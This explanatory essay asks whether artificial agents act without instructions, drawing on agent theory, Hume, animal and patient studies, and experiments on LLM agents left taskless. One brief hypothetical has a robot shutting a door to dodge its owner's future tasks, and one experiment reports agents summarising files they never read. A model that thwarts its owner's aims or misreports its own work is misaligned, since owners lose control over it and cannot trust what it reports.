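# Would an artificial agent act without instructions? Passivity, initiative and the design of artificial drives

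## What does it mean for a machine to act without being told to?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include robots, trading programs and chatbots with access to tools, and some definitions also include thermostats. People tell most of these systems what to do by typing a request, pressing a button or naming a destination. Switching a system on and watching it without giving it any instructions seems an easy way to find out whether it would act on its own.

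Without instructions, a robot vacuum cleaner may leave its dock after an hour, while a chatbot, though far more capable, will show an empty text box for as long as the power lasts. Asking whether anything happens combines four questions: what makes the computation run at all, what starts a particular stretch of activity, what selects that activity from those possible, and what keeps it going until it ends. The difference in behavior is therefore not enough to conclude that the vacuum cleaner has initiative and the chatbot lacks it.

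An *instruction* is a message from a person or another program that specifies what to do. A *trigger* is whatever starts a stretch of activity, such as a message, a clock or a sensor reading, and it need not specify what to do. The table answers the four questions for each of five cases. One case is a foraging robot, which roams a floor collecting objects and drives to a charging post when its battery runs low.

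| | What makes the computation run? | What starts a stretch of activity? | What chooses the activity? | What keeps it going? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Mains power or a battery, all the time | The room cools below the dial setting | A fixed rule with two outcomes, heat on or heat off | The gap between room and setting |
| Chatbot | A server, for the seconds a reply takes | A user's message | The message, together with the model's training | Text generation, until the reply is complete |
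| Agent on a timer | A server, whenever a program calls the model | The clock | Standing instructions that somebody wrote earlier, and what the model finds when it looks | The program that keeps calling the model |
| Foraging robot | An on-board battery, all the time | Low charge, or an object in view | A program that weighs charge against nearby objects | Charge still low, or objects still lying about |
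| Cat | Metabolism, all the time | Hunger, a noise, the time of day | Competing needs, habit, whatever is within reach | The need, until it fades or another outweighs it |

The agent on a timer needs nobody present when it starts, but someone's earlier instructions determine what it does. Observers who see it start at six in the morning and sort the mail may credit it with initiative, although it differs from the chatbot only in what triggers it.

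### How a language model runs

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a very large mathematical function that computes only when another program calls it. The calling program first turns the text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model uses these to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The call ends when the program picks a stop token, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists this as the most common way for a response to end. A response can also end because the model refuses or because the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, is full. Anthropic explains elsewhere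 that a developer can also supply strings of text that halt generation when they appear.

After that, the model computes nothing more for the conversation. Its parameters stay the same, and the same copy may be serving other people in the meantime. The server may store some results of the call to avoid recomputing them if the same opening text comes back, but the stored results don't change between calls.

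A chatbot that writes a program or books a flight has to call its model many times in a row. An *agent loop* is the program that makes these calls, carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The loop first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. It contains the developers' instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the agent's permissions, the folder it is working in and, at the end, the user's message. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the loop runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One user message can set off hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends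 when the model outputs a message for the user and no tool request, and control returns to the user.

The model retains nothing between those calls, so Codex sends it the whole history each time, or a condensed version once the history grows too long. Codex therefore looks like one worker on one job because of the transcript and the loop. Its persistence also depends partly on the loop, since the model can output a request for the next step, but nothing would act on that request without the loop.

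The wait for a human is also a feature of the loop. At the point where Codex hands control back to the user, another program could feed in the time of day or call the model again, and the rounds would continue. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) writes that most publicly available language models can't initiate action because engineers build them as request-response systems, and she finds no principle that bars a machine from having this ability. In animals, the ability to plan never occurs without the ability to start acting. Language models can plan without being able to initiate action, which she takes as evidence that the pairing of these abilities in animals is an accident of evolution. The way the loop works supports her explanation of the passivity, but keeping the loop running wouldn't determine what a model would do with the extra calls.

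The contents of the prompt also complicate the newcomer's experiment. Before a user types anything, Codex gives the model several blocks of text, some of them instructions. Developers have usually told a language-model agent quite a lot before any user gives it a task.

### Reacting and taking the initiative

Long before language models, computer scientists argued over the word "agent", including the role of initiative. *Intelligent agents*, an influential survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), lists four properties. Autonomy means operating without direct intervention by people or others, with some control over one's own actions and internal state. Social ability means interacting with other agents. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding in good time to changes in it. Pro-activeness means that agents "do not simply act in response to their environment" but also show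 goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative".

Their illustration is a digital assistant on an office computer. An email arrives with the news that a conference has accepted the owner's paper. "Without prompting", the assistant consults databases and presents the cheapest ways to travel there. No instruction mentions travel, so this counts as *self-initiated activity*, meaning activity whose start and content no current instruction specifies. Initiative in this sense can still have a trigger, which here is the email. The assistant adds the step from "paper accepted" to "trip needed".

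Reactivity, as this list uses the word, is a desirable ability, but a *reactive system* is limited because it acts only in response to a present input. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a motion-activated light switch, which can only initiate one of a fixed set of responses. They place a smart vacuum cleaner a little higher, since it learns a map of the room, periodically starts itself to check for dust and switches itself off when it finds little.

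Franklin and Graesser (1996) emphasise the agent's agenda in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*. They define an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses that environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of ...", and whose actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, they argue, because its output does not normally alter its later input, and because it runs once and then lies "in a coma" until it is called again. They ask about a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month, but do not pursue the question. Such a program would presumably still fail, because starting on a set date does not make its pay slips affect what it later reads.

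Franklin and Graesser use "own" broadly in this definition. It covers drives that evolved, as in animals, and goals that somebody else designed, as in software. An agenda is a system's own if the system contains it, whoever wrote it. By that standard a thermostat has its own agenda, and they accept it as an agent, remarking that odd things happen at the extremes. But this conflicts with their claim that every agent is goal-oriented, which they gloss as not simply acting in response to the environment, because a thermostat only responds to its environment. A thermostat has a goal but doesn't take the initiative, so these are separate properties.

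### Goals, drives and rewards

From here on, a *goal* is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances. A warm room is a thermostat's goal in this sense because the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window in winter. This doesn't imply that it has a mental picture of a warm room. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, use the word more loosely, to mean a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. They count anything that serves a goal as an agent, including a cup while someone is using it to hold coffee, though they grant that the cup does not possess the goal. The cup has no goal in the stricter sense, because it holds coffee only while upright and does nothing to stay upright.

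Luck and d'Inverno's account of where goals come from is more useful. If an agent gets its goals from another agent, which got them from a third, the chain has to start with something that generates its own goals. They call this an autonomous agent and say that it needs motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to form goals and that affect how it pursues them. Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

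They then imagine a robot in a car factory. Without power, it can do little more than hold things up or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it can move its arms, but only at random. Given the goal of fitting tyres, it becomes an agent and fits them for as long as it has that goal. The autonomous version has three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement produces the goal of fitting tyres. Without anyone ordering it, hunger may replace that goal with recharging when the power level drops, and self-preservation produces the goal of a pause when the machine has worked so long that it risks overheating.

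The designer chose the robot's three motivations, but the robot's charge and its rule for weighing them determined when it broke off to recharge. One could object that the chain of goals still ends with the designer, because the motivations came from outside the robot. But if an outside origin disqualified them, it would also disqualify the cat's hunger, which came from natural selection. A more serious gap, which Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge, is that their framework does not explain how a motivation turns into a goal. They also insist that autonomy is all or nothing. Chai and Railton treat it as one of seven dimensions of agency, alongside planning and learning, and each is a matter of degree. That fits the table better, since a system may depend on people to choose its activity but hardly at all to start it. On Chai and Railton's account, people still set most of the goals of today's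 AI systems, which are free mainly in how they form sub-goals and carry out plans.

A *drive* is a lasting internal variable or signal that makes some kinds of activity more likely, whatever the current task. It corresponds roughly to what Luck and d'Inverno call a motivation. The foraging robot's battery level is a drive if the control program uses it. The term does not imply that the robot feels anything.

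*Reward* is easily confused with both. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to get higher numbers. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After training, the program usually plays without receiving any reward, and whatever tendency it has to win is stored in its parameters, so it has a goal without an ongoing reward. Reward works as a drive only if something keeps computing it while the system acts and its level steers what the system does next.

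Designers can also give an agent the option of doing nothing, called the *null action*. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a 1990s program that wandered through a computer's file system, compressing and backing up files. One of its components put it to sleep when the machine was busy. Language models have an equivalent. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* covers empty responses, where Claude completes its turn without producing any content. In both cases, a computation ran and resulted in inactivity. By contrast, when nobody has written to a chatbot, the model has not been called. It had no opportunity to speak, so its silence is no evidence about what it tends to do.

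### "It only reacts to inputs"

The common argument that a computer has no initiative because it only reacts to its inputs would also deny initiative to every animal. A cat asleep in a dark, silent room still receives signals from its stomach, bladder, joints and skin, and a change in some of those signals makes it get up and go to its bowl. The sponge larva, the simplest animal Chai and Railton discuss, has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it still reacts to inputs, swimming towards light and dodging threats, and finds a place on the reef to settle.

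There is a real difference somewhere near this argument, and a little notation brings it out. Write *u* for the input at a given moment, *x* for the system's internal state and *a* for its action. In a purely reactive system the action depends on the input alone:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*u*ₜ)

In a system with an internal state, the action depends on that state as well, and the state itself changes from one moment to the next:

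*a*ₜ = *f*(*u*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *x*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

If the input stays constant, the reactive system repeats itself forever or, if it contains some randomness, keeps the same odds of each action. The other system may act differently. A cat that ignored its bowl at noon eats from it at five, in the same kitchen with the same food, because *x* now includes an emptier stomach. The foraging robot heads for its charging post for a similar reason.

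Whether a machine acts without input depends largely on what counts as part of the machine. The robot's turn for home is a reaction to input if its battery gauge belongs to the outside world, and the timer agent's early start comes from within if the clock belongs to the agent. Since either side can win the argument about inputs by changing what counts as part of the system, it is better to specify what the system includes before asking whether it has initiative.

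Apart from the randomness in sampling tokens, a language model during a single call fits the first equation, with the entire prompt as *u*. In an agent loop, the transcript acts as *x*, because each output changes the next prompt. The model itself is still reactive, but the larger system of model, loop and transcript is not reactive while the loop runs. When the loop returns control to the user, *g* stops operating and the transcript stays the same however long the user is silent, whereas a cat left alone keeps getting hungrier.

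## Could a machine be intelligent and have no impulse to act?

Hunger moves a cat to look for food, and knowing where the food is wouldn't be enough without it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought the same was true of people. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought reasoning could establish what is true and which actions lead to which results, but couldn't make anyone care about a result. If he was right, a machine could have vast knowledge and no impulse to use it.

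### The Humean argument

The argument has had many versions since Hume. A modern one runs like this:

1. Beliefs represent how things are.
2. To act for the sake of a result, an agent needs something besides beliefs: a want, which represents how things are to be.
3. Beliefs, and reasoning from beliefs, don't produce wants by themselves.
4. So a system that has only beliefs will not act for the sake of anything.

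Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the source of the usual example of how beliefs differ from wants. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the list says "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and wants are like the shopper's.

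Suppose a household machine believes that rain is coming in through a window and that pressing a certain button will close it. Neither belief makes it prefer a dry floor to a wet one. Adding the belief that its owner likes dry floors doesn't help, because the machine still needs some tendency to do what its owner likes.

Hume's conclusion applies only to acting for the sake of a result. Many things move without doing that, such as a motion-activated light, which comes on without wanting anything. We therefore can't infer from his argument whether a machine without wants would keep still.

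### Can a belief move an agent by itself?

Critics of Hume mostly attack the claim that beliefs never produce wants. Some moral philosophers hold that a woman who sincerely believes she ought to help a stranger is already moved, at least a little, to help. Thomas Nagel made a related point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but argued that the desire often explains nothing. For example, someone who has just eaten may still shop for tomorrow's dinner. On Nagel's account, recognizing that she will be hungry can move her to shop, and saying that she "wants to provide for tomorrow" only restates that it moved her.

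Humeans reply that some people, such as the exhausted and the depressed, believe they ought to do something and still don't do it. The critics answer that such a belief moves people only to the extent that they are rational, and that exhaustion and depression interfere with rationality. Such examples rarely settle the dispute, because each side can redescribe the other's cases.

With a machine, one can at least look at what an internal state connects to. In a fire system, for example, the state "fire in room 4" might both record the fire and open the sprinklers in that room. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) called states with this double role pushmi-pullyu representations, and gave the example of the honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. If such states count as beliefs, a system that has only beliefs can act.

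A Humean would say that the sensor's connection to the sprinklers plays the role of a desire. Another engineer could have connected the same sensor to a logbook, and both systems would then have the same information, but only one would spray water. This view seems right for machines. It also implies that a machine's moral knowledge wouldn't determine how it behaves. A language model can write a correct sentence about what somebody ought to do, but whether any action follows depends on its training and on the program that handles its output.

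### A mind that looks for a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence, believed in the late 1990s that he had solved this problem. He imagined a mind that starts with no goals and doesn't know whether anything is worth pursuing. If nothing is, all its choices are equally good, so it loses nothing by searching. But something might be, he argued, and that possibility gives the mind a reason to find out what it is.

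Suppose a mind believes there is a 1% chance that something is worth pursuing. If so, searching for it would achieve 100 units of value and idling would achieve none. Otherwise, neither would achieve anything. The expected value of searching is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, while that of idling is 0. Greater intelligence would improve the search, so the mind would also have reason to make itself smarter.

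But the 1 gives the mind a reason to act only if it already prefers more value to less. That preference is a goal, though a very abstract one. A mind without it could make the same calculation, correctly conclude that 1 is greater than 0, and still do nothing. The argument also assumes that searching for the unknown valuable thing would help. For all the mind knows, the best course is to leave everything alone, and without evidence either way, the two possibilities may cancel out.

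Yudkowsky rejected the argument in essays from 2008. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he pointed out that a mind is a physical system, and that for any argument one can describe a system that receives it and then does something else. He traced his earlier mistake to assuming that whatever is right must be able to persuade every possible mind. A machine with the goal of finding out what is worth doing might well be very active, but that goal, like any other, would have to come from its design or training.

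### Indifference is not passivity

The failure of that argument doesn't mean that a mind without goals would sit still. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between options with uncertain results, gives a way to check. It represents preferences by a utility *U*(*s*), a number that is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome *s*. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

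*EU*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

An agent that follows the theory takes the action with the highest expected utility. If it cares about nothing, every outcome has the same utility *c*. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1, so every action has expected utility *c* too. The theory therefore doesn't favor any action, and what the agent does next depends on how its program breaks ties.

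Suppose a robot has ten options at each step: nine movements and the null action of staying still. If all ten are tied and it picks at random, it moves nine times in ten. The chance that it stays still for three steps in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The result resembles Luck and d'Inverno's car-factory robot when that robot has power but no goal. The random movements are technically self-initiated, but they aren't aimed at anything.

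If every movement carries a penalty of 0.01 and waiting carries none, waiting scores *c* and each movement scores *c* − 0.01. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will then wait for ever. A penalty of a million would have the same effect, because moving earns no extra reward to offset it. But this agent is no longer indifferent, because somebody had to write a preference for saving effort into its program.

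Many learning programs choose each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(*EU*/*T*), where *T* is called the temperature, rather than always taking the highest score. At a high temperature the program nearly ignores small differences in score, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best option. The table gives the share of steps on which the robot moves under several rules.

| How the robot chooses | All ten options equal | Each movement costs 0.01 |
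|---|---|---|
| At random among the best options | 90% | 0% |
| The first of the best options on its list, with waiting at the top | 0% | 0% |
| The first of the best options on its list, with waiting at the bottom | 100% | 0% |
| By probability, temperature 1 | 90% | 89.9% |
| By probability, temperature 0.001 | 90% | 0.04% |

Robots with identical preferences can lie still or never stop moving, depending on a line of code that most programmers would consider a minor detail. If an agent has no utilities at all, its decision rule has nothing to compare, and the program may crash or fall back on some default.

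Even a preference for saving effort doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay at rest. Suppose each movement takes 0.01 units of effort, and the robot predicts that its owner will put it through ten movements tomorrow unless it shuts a door today, which takes one movement. If it minimizes total effort over both days, it will shut the door, using 0.01 units instead of 0.10. Reliable passivity therefore requires something more in the robot's design, just as activity has to come from the design.

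### Mice that starve beside their food

Experiments on animals show that some of the same parts can be separated. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, bred mice that could not make dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. They disabled the gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine, then restored the enzyme in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related chemical, so that the mice would lack only dopamine.

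A few weeks after birth, these mice moved very little and stopped feeding. Zhou and Palmiter then injected them with L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. Within minutes the mice were more active than normal ones and ate more. With continued injections they grew almost normally. The brain circuits for moving and feeding had evidently developed without dopamine, but the mice needed dopamine to use them. A dose works for only about ten hours, according to Palmiter (2008), *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, and without daily treatment the mice starve by four weeks of age.

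The dopamine-deficient mice failed to eat even when their bodies registered that they were short of energy. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) describes experiments in which mice were given insulin, which lowers blood sugar, or a compound that stops cells from using sugar. Normal mice responded by eating. The dopamine-deficient mice did not, although their bodies corrected their blood sugar in a broadly normal way, so they must have detected the shortage. A robot's battery gauge could likewise work perfectly and have no influence on what the robot does.

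Later evidence complicates the picture of dopamine-deficient mice as able to eat but never starting to. Sotak, Hnasko and colleagues (2005), in *Dysregulation of dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum inhibits feeding*, describe the animals as unable to "initiate sufficient feeding". But Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, saw considerable initiative when they filmed adult mice in their home cages. They had kept the mice alive on L-DOPA and observed six animals per group one and three days after the last dose. The deficient mice hardly moved while the lights were on but became active after dark. One day after the last dose, they moved about as much in the dark as normal mice.

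Fujita and colleagues also gave the mice a soft gel, because they have difficulty with hard pellets. The mice went to this food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long at it, even after three days, yet they ate much less. Part of the starvation therefore seems to come from how little they eat once they start. With six animals per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups behaved alike, but the result is enough to rule out the idea that these mice never start a meal on their own.

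Fujita and colleagues suspect that other brain systems had partly taken over. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, stopped normal mice from eating for the three hours the team analysed, but it didn't significantly reduce eating in the deficient mice. The team also couldn't tell whether an internal clock or the lights going out roused the animals at night. To find out, they would need to test the mice in constant light or constant darkness. The same uncertainty arises with any machine that starts up at a regular hour if something else in the room changes at that hour.

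### Patients who act when someone asks

Some people with brain damage lose the ability to start things on their own but can still do them. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who had recovered from poisoning that affected the brain. Their intellectual abilities were normal and they had little or no trouble moving. They were strikingly inert when left alone, but became active when someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures help to select and start movements. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001), whose title is one of several names for the condition, added that patients typically report an empty mind when nobody is stimulating them.

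Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a severe case. Mr M dived into his pool, swam a few strokes and stopped. He sank, aware that he was drowning and that a few kicks would bring him up, but kicked only when his daughter jumped in to save him. Doctors found two large brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia. Over the following weeks he began spending whole days in bed, and his wife thought he would have starved if she hadn't told him to eat. An 18-year-old woman with the same condition sat on a beach as the shade moved away from her. She felt the heat but didn't move, and suffered second-degree burns. Such patients can pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on.

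Mr M's near-drowning fits Hume's view that knowing what would help is not enough to move anyone. Hunger and pain fit it less well, because they look like wants and these patients feel them without acting on them. Denying that hunger is a real want when it moves nobody would protect the theory only by definition. *Drowning Mr. M* also bears on the claim that value judgements move people by themselves. A retired teacher in her seventies called her nephew's death "quite tragic" but added that it was no longer such a big deal to her. She could still make the judgement, but it no longer moved her. Hume's critics can reply that the damage had impaired her rationality in the relevant sense, although the patients' test results make that harder to defend.

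*Disconnecting force from money*, an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, narrows down what is missing by comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine and often causes apathy. In one task, the researchers told people how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, people could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. A sensor measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

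The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the sums on offer, but only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the amount. In the patients with auto-activation deficit, the brain still registered the prize's value and could control the hand, but the value did not affect how hard they squeezed. Luck and d'Inverno left a similar gap between motivations and goals.

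People who can do things when asked but otherwise sit idle resemble chatbots only in a limited way. A patient's brain works and receives signals from the body all day, so doctors can learn something about how it responds from the patient's idleness. A chatbot's model computes nothing between messages and, unlike the patient, hasn't lost an earlier ability to start things.

The patients' idleness may depend on how brains work. *Drowning Mr. M* compares the basal ganglia to a switch that determines whether the frontal lobe, where planning takes place, becomes active. If that is roughly right, people act only when the switch turns on, and damage leaves them still because it stays off. Similarly, the robot penalised 0.01 per movement stays put until something is worth more than 0.01. A machine could instead be set to move unless something stops it, and the same kind of damage might then make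 it restless. Even the patients were not completely inactive. Two of the three that Laplane and colleagues described had repetitive behaviours resembling compulsions, and a patient in *Drowning Mr. M* lay in bed unable to stop counting the ceiling tiles.

### Flies that turn without a cue

Fruit flies can be active without an outside prompt. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued each fly to a small copper hook and let it fly on the spot for 30 minutes inside an evenly lit drum. A sensor measured how hard the fly tried to turn left or right. For 13 of the flies, the drum was blank, white and stationary, so their view never changed. Two comparison groups of 13 flew in drums with a stripe or a regular pattern, which rotated in response to their attempts to turn.

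The flies in the blank drum kept making sharp turns. The input *u* was as constant as the experimenters could make it, but the action *a* still varied, so the cause must have been the internal state *x* or random noise. Many scientists would have guessed noise, and Maye and colleagues tested for it by measuring the time between turns.

If noise triggered the fly's turns at a steady average rate, the gaps between turns would be distributed like those between the clicks of a Geiger counter, but long gaps were too common. A rate that drifts at random can also produce many long gaps, so the team shuffled the order of each fly's gaps and compared a statistic that depends on order. The shuffled sequences rarely matched the real one, which means the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns. When the team ran the same test on an artificial series made with a randomly drifting rate, they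 found no significant difference between the original and shuffled sequences.

They also tried to predict the later part of each recording from the earlier part. The forecasts improved when the model allowed small differences to have disproportionately large effects. They inferred that a small number of interacting processes in the fly's brain, operating in an unstable state, start the turns. They call this mechanism an initiator, but their evidence for it is behavioural and they did not locate it. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a later analysis of the same data, also reports low randomness.

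These findings don't mean that the fly lacks drives. Its view was constant, but its energy reserves and the state of its muscles presumably changed, and Maye and colleagues assume that a fly in this position is highly motivated to escape. They suggest that the pattern of turns may be an evolved way of searching, since similar patterns are efficient for finding scarce, scattered food. They also excluded flies that made fewer than 300 turns, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a fly would do almost nothing.

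A computer model that Maye and colleagues adapted for comparison bears more directly on machines. It consists of three connected signal generators. One activates the other two, which produce left and right turns and suppress each other so that both don't fire at once. The model imitated a fly poorly, because the team could adjust it to produce either fly-like output or the mathematical sign of instability, but not both. Still, it turned left and right without any input, although it had no goal, no beliefs about its surroundings and nothing that corresponded to a need.

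## What do language-model agents do when they are given no task?

The flies in the blank drum kept turning because their brains were always running, whereas a language model runs only when a program calls it. To see what a model does without a task, researchers have to keep calling it, and each call has to contain some text. Since 2025, several research groups have done this with prompts that set no task or let the model choose what to do. Their agents nearly always did something. In the largest experiment the activity produced little, and its amount and kind depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

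### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of that year three times each. Whenever a model finished a response, a loop called it again with the full history, and each run stopped after ten cycles. The agent could keep notes in a memory that lasted across cycles and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. It couldn't run programs or affect anything outside the experiment. Its prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

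The agents found something to do in all 18 runs. Szeider sorted the runs by what the agent mainly did:

| Model | Built a project | Experimented on its own behavior | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

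One o3 run began with ant colonies. Some route-finding programs imitate the chemical trails that ants use to mark good paths, and the agent proposed adding a chemical that marks bad ones. It worked out the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. Because it couldn't run the program, it checked the code step by step and found four bugs. In a Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its stored description of itself. In a Claude Opus run, the agent took up the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

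The consistency within each model is striking, but Szeider ran each model only three times. The randomness in token sampling was also very low, which tends to make repeated runs similar, although Grok 4 varied most with that setting at zero.

The operator's replies affected what some agents did, so Szeider's later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), overstates the case in claiming that "whatever emerges comes from the model". The Claude Sonnet agents sent the operator about eight messages per run, and the o3 agents fewer than one. The operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration. When the operator questioned a link that the Opus agent had drawn to a theorem in logic, the agent switched to scientific theories. The same agent dwelt on finitude in its last cycles, after the operator mentioned being mortal.

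No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session ended. The lack of requests is more informative than the lack of attempts to keep running, because the agents could have asked the operator for anything. With only a notebook and a message channel, they had hardly any means of prolonging their runs, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence about what a better-equipped agent would do.

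### Can the agents' own explanations help?

After its failed prediction, the Gemini agent wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its self-description first. A later experiment gives reason for caution about reading this as a report of a drive. Szeider reports giving four models a task that they couldn't complete, because the program rejected every submission with a new demand. At each step, the models rated how unpleasant the situation was on a scale from 1 to 7. In half of the runs, they had a tool that only returned a message saying that it had reset their processing state. In the other half, the tool returned a neutral message. The ratings dropped by 1.17 points on average after the models used the first tool, but changed little after they used the second.

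The models may have been producing text that fitted the story, or the message may have changed an internal state that they then reported correctly. Szeider argues that the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and that in either case such ratings don't show how the task is going.

Models' statements about themselves can still help to predict what they will pick. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models were offered pairs of these tasks and had to choose one and do it. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Models strongly avoided a task when told it was futile. But the researchers supplied both options and required a choice, so these results concern how models choose between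 activities, not what makes them start one.

### Busy reading

Szeider's agents had almost nothing to work on except their own notes. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave theirs the records of an invented office. They wrote four sets of files, covering a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. Each set contained work that an attentive employee might take on, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data and shortages that can be seen only by comparing two files. Nobody messaged the agent during a run, and the files changed only if the agent edited them.

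The agent could list, read and write files, create folders, run simple programs and end the run by calling "finish". Ten models, many of them small, were tested with four prompts. Three were open-ended: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. The experiment repeated every combination of conditions 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

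Under the open-ended prompts, agents read the office records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half, which means many agents summarized files they hadn't opened.

Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3% of the open-ended runs as "idle", meaning that the agent wrote no file and kept going until it reached the limit on turns or time. An idle agent could still be very busy. Across all the runs, agents spent 84.1% of turns exploring the files, and in about a third of those turns they were re-reading something. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns and ended by re-reading the introductory file from turn 1. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same files and prompt, read everything once and called "finish" on turn 9.

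That second run was unusual. The agent read at least five of the records, wrote nothing and then stopped by choice in only 2.7% of open-ended runs. Agents could choose "finish", a null action, on every turn, but most of those that did no useful work didn't stop.

The averages don't show the very large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of open-ended runs in which each model produced a document or set itself a task. For comparison, it includes 1,000 earlier runs (750 open-ended) in which the same models worked in a folder with only a few files and no office records.

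| Model | Folder without office records | Public-service records |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% |

With the office records, four models account for more than 90% of the productive runs. The overall rate of productive runs was 16.0% without the records and hardly changed when they were added, but the rates for individual models rose or fell a lot. Gemma's zero in the first column means little, because the program failed to parse more than half of its actions in those runs.

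These figures are only a rough guide to useful work. Llama counts as productive in a third of its runs but wrote a file in only a tenth of them, because announcing a task to itself was enough to count. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 32.2%, although about half of its runs ended with a file that could be checked against the records. The program gave each turn only one label, and it sometimes labelled a turn as something other than productive even though the agent wrote a file in it. Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as generic templates, in 52% of its runs. The researchers' own university, which wasn't looking for productivity, chose Mistral Small to advise applicants, partly because none of the few files the model wrote was boilerplate or contradicted the records.

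### Agents with nobody to ask

In 32.4% of the open-ended runs with office records, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction or a clarification. For GPT-4.1 mini the figure was 62%. But Kozachek and Srivastava gave the agent no action for addressing a user, so an agent that would have asked a question appears in their results as inactive. The loop called the model again without an answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have sent the question to the user and stopped.

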